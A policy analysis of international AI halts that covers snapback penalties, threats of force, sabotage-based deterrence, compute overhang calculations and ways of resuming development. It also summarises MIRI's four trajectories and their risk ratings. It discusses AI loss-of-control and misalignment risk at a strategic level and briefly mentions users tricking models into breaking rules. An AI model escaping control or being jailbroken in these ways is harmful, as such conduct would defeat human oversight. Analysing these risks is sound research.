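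Snapback can only restore penalties that governments have lifted. It had little left to take from Iran, and it would have little to take from China if the United States had kept its chip controls throughout. Restored controls would also stop only future deliveries, so if China had imported 500,000 chips in the meantime, it would still have them. Members could limit this problem by releasing chips in small batches, or by renting out computing time in foreign data centres instead of selling chips.

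The mechanism should last as long as the limits it protects. The version in the Iran nuclear deal had an expiry date, so the Europeans had to trigger it before then or lose it, however the talks were going.

### Whether threats prevent war or cause it

Governments that threaten force could start the war they want to prevent. A country that expects an attack might hide its data centres, speed up its work or mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of an invasion. The attackers might also be wrong about what the country is building. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that inspectors never found. Evidence about AI could be even less certain, since satellite images cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing.

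MIRI says on If Anyone Builds It that governments should make clear in advance that they would use force, so that nobody miscalculates. Scher and colleagues add that other agreements often leave such threats unstated, and that stating them also lets negotiators limit when a country may act on them.

An explicit threat makes a country less likely to start a project but probably makes war more likely if it starts one anyway. Suppose that under a vague threat, a country has a 20% chance of starting a project, and a start has a 30% chance of leading to war. The overall risk of war is then 6%. If an explicit threat raises the chance that a start leads to war to 90%, it reduces the overall risk only if it cuts the chance of a start to below 6.7%. The overall risk would be 4.5% if the chance of a start fell to 5%, but 9% if it fell only to 10%. MIRI might accept the 9% risk, because it considers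 superintelligence worse than almost any war.

MIRI cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a limited action that shows this method has worked before. That example now looks much weaker, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran eight months later and named its nuclear programme among their reasons. Years of open threats had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium to 60%, though they may have helped keep it from building a bomb.

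Countries also find it hard to threaten a state that can retaliate. After its nuclear test in 2006, North Korea faced UN sanctions rather than an attack. In the scenario on MIRI's website, a coalition of great powers confronts one reckless government, and a clear threat might well succeed. But if the talks fail because the United States or China refuses a halt, the target of any threat will have nuclear weapons.

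The threat may also be illegal, since the UN Charter prohibits threatening force that would be unlawful to use. A government that has halted alone should therefore end its published escalation ladder at the Security Council.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Some people would rather rely on the threat of sabotage than on a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals will disable any project that seems likely to give one country dominance, starting with espionage and covert tampering and resorting to missiles if necessary. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and expect it to hold without lengthy negotiations. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would last, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. Their approach would survive failed talks, but each side would have to notice a dangerous project in time and agree with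 its rival about which projects were dangerous, and both would be harder without inspectors.

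## Resuming development after a halt is abandoned

A government that wants to keep a halt may still have to give it up. Scher and colleagues, who would like the limits to last for decades if necessary, acknowledge that world leaders may one day have to choose between the danger that a covert project builds superintelligence and the danger of nullifying the agreement and building it themselves. If they decide to build, developers may be able to advance much faster than they could before the halt, because chip factories and perhaps researchers will have kept working.

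### How an overhang builds up

An overhang is the gap between the AI systems developers have built and the ones they could quickly build if the law allowed it. A common measure is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods.

Suppose that the number of usable chips doubles every year and algorithms improve sixfold. After a three-year pause on training alone, the largest possible run would have

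2^3 × 6^3 = 8 × 216 = 1,728

times the effective compute of the largest run before the pause. If the pause also stopped research, only the chips would have accumulated, and the factor would be 8.

Under a compute ceiling, some of this growth happens early, because developers can use the new methods in small runs. Suppose the largest run before the halt used 10^26 FLOP and the law then set a ceiling of 10^24. Three years later, developers would have enough chips for a run of 8 × 10^26. The table compares the effective compute of runs of different sizes at that point with that of the old frontier.

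| Size of run after three years | If research stopped | If research continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the ceiling) | 0.01 times the old frontier | 2.2 times |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.1 times | 22 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | equal to it | 216 times |
| 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 times | 1,728 times |

The first two tenfold increases would only return developers to the kind of system they already knew, unless research had continued during the halt. In that case, developers would pass the old frontier while staying under the ceiling, and every increase after that would produce systems nobody had seen before.

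Research can also advance in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If researchers made a discovery like that during a halt, developers could use it as soon as the halt ended.

Other assumptions give larger numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that a three-year pause would allow a jump of about 32,000 times. The commenter multiplied 64 for three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, 64 for better algorithms, and 8 for companies doubling their spending each year. The first factor is probably too high, since Nvidia had been releasing a new generation about every two years. One or two generations in three years would reduce the total to between 2,000 and 8,000. Spending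 does belong in the calculation, because investors may put more money into a single run if existing models have become profitable during the pause.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies the same reasoning to Plan A in *AI 2040*, which would pause software progress while companies kept adding chips. In that scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and a day or less in 2040.

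Plan A would also create an overhang of methods. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately.

### Objections and evidence

*Against argument from overhang risk* gives the main argument for expecting a smaller jump when development resumes. A pause would reduce demand for new chips, factories, research and staff, so all of them would grow more slowly. Many steps in AI development also have to happen in sequence, and companies might need almost as long to complete them after a pause as before it. Safety researchers lose time to an overhang only if developers use it up within months instead of advancing gradually over a year or two.

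Several commenters replied that a pause on the largest training runs would barely affect demand for chips, because companies would still need them for existing models, video games and robots. The post cited the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence that other bottlenecks would slow developers down after a pause, but one commenter drew the opposite conclusion from it and expected a spike, because Nvidia would keep releasing better chips during the pause.

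For a halt like the one in the MIRI draft, the commenters are probably right about chips, because people could keep using existing models. But the post is probably right about research, because the draft would restrict it.

*Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a laboratory that resumes would fall somewhere between continuing at its old rate and catching up to where it would have been. If developers recovered half of the missed growth, measured in orders of magnitude, the 1,728-fold jump would shrink to about 42-fold. That would still be large, but much closer to the steps developers have taken before.

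Another objection is that a halt gives researchers time to make AI safer. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, argues that the danger depends heavily on how much people know about alignment when an intelligence explosion starts, and that this knowledge should grow during the pause. The reviewer adds that an explosion need not happen as fast as possible, because people and AI systems would have some influence over its pace.

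Forethought accepts that the overhang matters less to a pessimist. If an intelligence explosion already has a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't add much to the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent an explosion, has much more to lose from a pause that removes the shortage.

There is little historical evidence of overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* summarises its answer as "No". A commenter on the LessWrong copy later examined the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The American navy seemed to show an overhang from the interwar years, and the Italian navy perhaps did too, but the other great powers' navies did not. Even the American case is doubtful, because a country preparing for a world war would have built ships quickly anyway.

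The burst of Soviet nuclear tests that ended the 1958 moratorium looks more like an overhang, but it doesn't show that Soviet weapons ended up better than they would have been without the moratorium. AI also differs from both cases in how easily developers can combine accumulated chips and methods.

### Keeping the overhang small

In case a plan fails, governments can limit how much computing hardware builds up in the meantime. Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips at first and letting capability grow slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if they decided that was safer. If they added chips first and then changed their minds, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that companies had spent heavily on.

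Forethought concedes two serious drawbacks. Larger models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones that rely on newer techniques, and a secret project could steal software much more easily than hardware.

Plan A would instead try to remove the overhang. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of its principles is that progress should be reversible, so new computing power would be destroyed if the agreement failed. In Forethought's account, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would need regular permission from China to keep running. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms.

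Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. Attacking would not help China win, because the Americans might already have copied their best model elsewhere. It could also leave China worse off, because countries would keep some older chips in storage and America would own most of them. China's computing power would then fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

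Governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop a cheater from rebuilding, and by 2040 these could make up most of the physical economy. Drafters should therefore assume that much of the overhang would remain if the halt broke down.

### Four ways to resume

How much a country gives up by restarting carefully depends on how much lead it still has. If it halted alone for three years, it lost its lead long ago. If a shared halt collapses, each side may be roughly where it was when the halt began, so the calculations below assume that the United States still has a six-month lead.

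| Way of resuming | Safety duties that survive | What uses up the lead |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Only those with their own legal basis, such as security for model weights | Reassembling teams and converting data centres |
| Raising the threshold in steps | All of them, with tests before each increase | Waiting between steps |
| Matching a rival's verified level | All of them, plus monitoring of the rival | Waiting for proof of what the rival has done |
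| One supervised national project | Security and testing, but the government supervises itself | Merging the companies and repairing any sabotage |

Lifting the limits all at once saves the most time, but companies would then race each other as well as the foreign rival. They could also go straight to a training run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP without first studying smaller models. A government might accept this if it believed a rival was weeks from building superintelligence, but its own developers would probably finish too late in that case.

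**Raising the threshold in steps** lets evaluators look for problems in a weaker system before developers train a stronger one. On 100,000 H100-class chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about a day and one of 10^26 takes less than 12 days, so testing would account for most of the delay. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two such waits, one after each of the first two steps, would use up four to six months of the six-month lead.

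A research ban during the halt makes it much easier to fit these steps within the country's lead. If the ban worked, the first two steps would only bring developers back to the old frontier, and the regulator could approve them after brief checks. It could then use most of the lead for testing before anyone went further. If research had continued, every step would need a full set of tests, and the country might run out of time before the last and most dangerous one.

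Somebody also has to approve each step. A critic of *AI 2040* objects that Plan A describes in detail how to make computing power visible and how the two countries could destroy each other's, but gives no procedures for making decisions. A national plan has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the limit stays in place until a panel agrees to raise it, one stubborn member can hold out until the lead is gone. If it rises automatically after a set period, a developer can wait out the tests. One compromise is to let the head of government overrule the panel after 60 days, but only by publishing the test results and signing the decision personally.

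**Matching a rival's verified level** fits Lifland's advice to resume as slowly as the country can without losing. The regulator would raise the ceiling only to the size of the largest training run it could confirm abroad. The country's developers would lag by however long it took to confirm that run and then repeat it, or about five months if confirmation took 60 days and the run took 93.

Estimation errors can push both countries' ceilings up. Suppose each country sets its ceiling to match the other's level but overestimates that level by 20%. After ten rounds, the ceiling would be about six times higher, even though neither side had tried to get ahead. Inspections would reduce the error, which is a reason to continue them even after the limits have failed.

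**One supervised national project** would bring the leading companies under a single authority. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that this could extend the country's lead by pooling chips and staff, and that a later halt would be simpler because there would be fewer developers to stop. They still consider the approach far too dangerous. They list seven ways it could fail, including too small a lead, theft, war, misalignment and an authoritarian seizure of power.

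One suggestion is that a government that resumed development anyway might aim for a specific strategic capability and avoid building superintelligence. It should also decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop. For example, if its researchers could not prevent users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, they would have reason to doubt that they could instil more complicated safety properties.

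### MIRI's four trajectories

Barnett and Scher, both at MIRI, compare four broad paths the world could take, rating them by their own judgement. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI and then probably use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence so that it can control AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with companies making most decisions. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep each other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to disrupt it, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

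| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship. Barnett and Scher endorse only the first path and call the other three "reckless and dangerous". They do not rank those three, but their ratings imply a partial ranking. They rate Threat of Sabotage at least as good as the US National Project on all four risks and better on two. They also rate it better than Light-Touch on loss of control and misuse, but with a higher risk of war.

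That would make sabotage the second-best outcome for most people who accept the ratings. This outcome is fragile because security at the main projects would have to keep out terrorists while still allowing rival governments to watch and disrupt the work.

The paths also need different amounts of political will and lead:

- A lasting halt needs the most agreement, since it has to be global. A large American lead could allow a short domestic pause first, but with a small lead or none, China would have to pause at the same time.
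- The national project needs a determined American government and a substantial lead that it can both measure and protect.
- Light-Touch needs almost no political will, and Barnett and Scher expect it to end once AI affects national security enough for governments to step in. Without better security, they also expect foreign governments to steal the leading models, which would erase much of any lead.
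- Sabotage needs little cooperation and works against a leader, because rivals would try to keep anyone from getting too far ahead.

If a halt lapses, the country returns to Light-Touch, which is rated high on two risks and low on none. This is a strong argument for deciding in advance what replaces the halt. But the ratings do not cover a country that keeps its inspectors, security rules and stepwise limits while it resumes development. That might carry less risk than Light-Touch, though a short lead would still pressure the regulator to approve each step.

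The AI Futures Project reverses part of MIRI's order. It prefers continued development under a strict agreement to a nearly complete pause, which it calls Plan S and considers the most promising alternative. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks Plan S would slow some useful safety research, face more danger from covert projects, and lose public support because the economy would grow more slowly. Under Plan A, citizens would receive a dividend of $45,000 in 2032. Someone who expects alignment to take decades will still prefer the pause, because money would not help if researchers ran out of time to solve it.

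A country that has resumed development can stop again. Barnett and Scher want any national project to be ready to switch to a halt if it finds its strategy too dangerous, though they acknowledge that the people in charge might have to give up power. MIRI recommends building the off switch even where a halt is not yet politically possible. A country whose halt has failed would already have much of it, including chip registers, trained inspectors and the legal power to close a data centre, and would be foolish to dismantle them.

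### Whether to prepare for failure

Planning for resumption may reduce the damage if a halt ends, but it may also make the halt more likely to end. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* argues for planning across several possible futures, and praises Barnett and Scher for considering how each of their four paths could turn out well. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but they discuss how to make one slightly safer because they think a government may well start one.

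The case against preparing is that a government with a restart plan has less to fear from abandoning its halt. Officials who would run the new programme might begin to argue for starting it, and a rival that learned of the plan might start preparing too.

If a lasting halt carries no risk of catastrophe, preparation is worthwhile when

chance the halt ends with preparation × risk after a prepared restart < chance it ends without preparation × risk after an unprepared restart.

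Suppose a halt has a 50% chance of ending if no one prepares for a restart. If preparation cuts the risk after a restart from 50% to 40%, it is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of the halt ending above 62.5%. For someone who thinks preparation would cut the risk only from 95% to 94%, the limit is about 50.5%, so almost any weakening of the halt would outweigh the benefit. People who consider alignment very hard therefore have good reason to distrust restart plans that look sensible to others.

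Much of the disagreement disappears if the plan covers only safety work. Barnett and Scher suggest listing detailed safety experiments for AI researchers to run, drafting trial safety cases, and rehearsing emergency procedures. None of this would start a large training run sooner. Reserving chips, keeping training teams together, and designing the next frontier model would, and a rival would be right to see those steps as preparations to race.

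The government also has to decide whether to publish the plan. Publishing the schedule may discourage a rival from leaving the halt by showing that it would gain only a short advantage. If a secret schedule leaked, it would look like evidence that the government had never meant to keep the halt.
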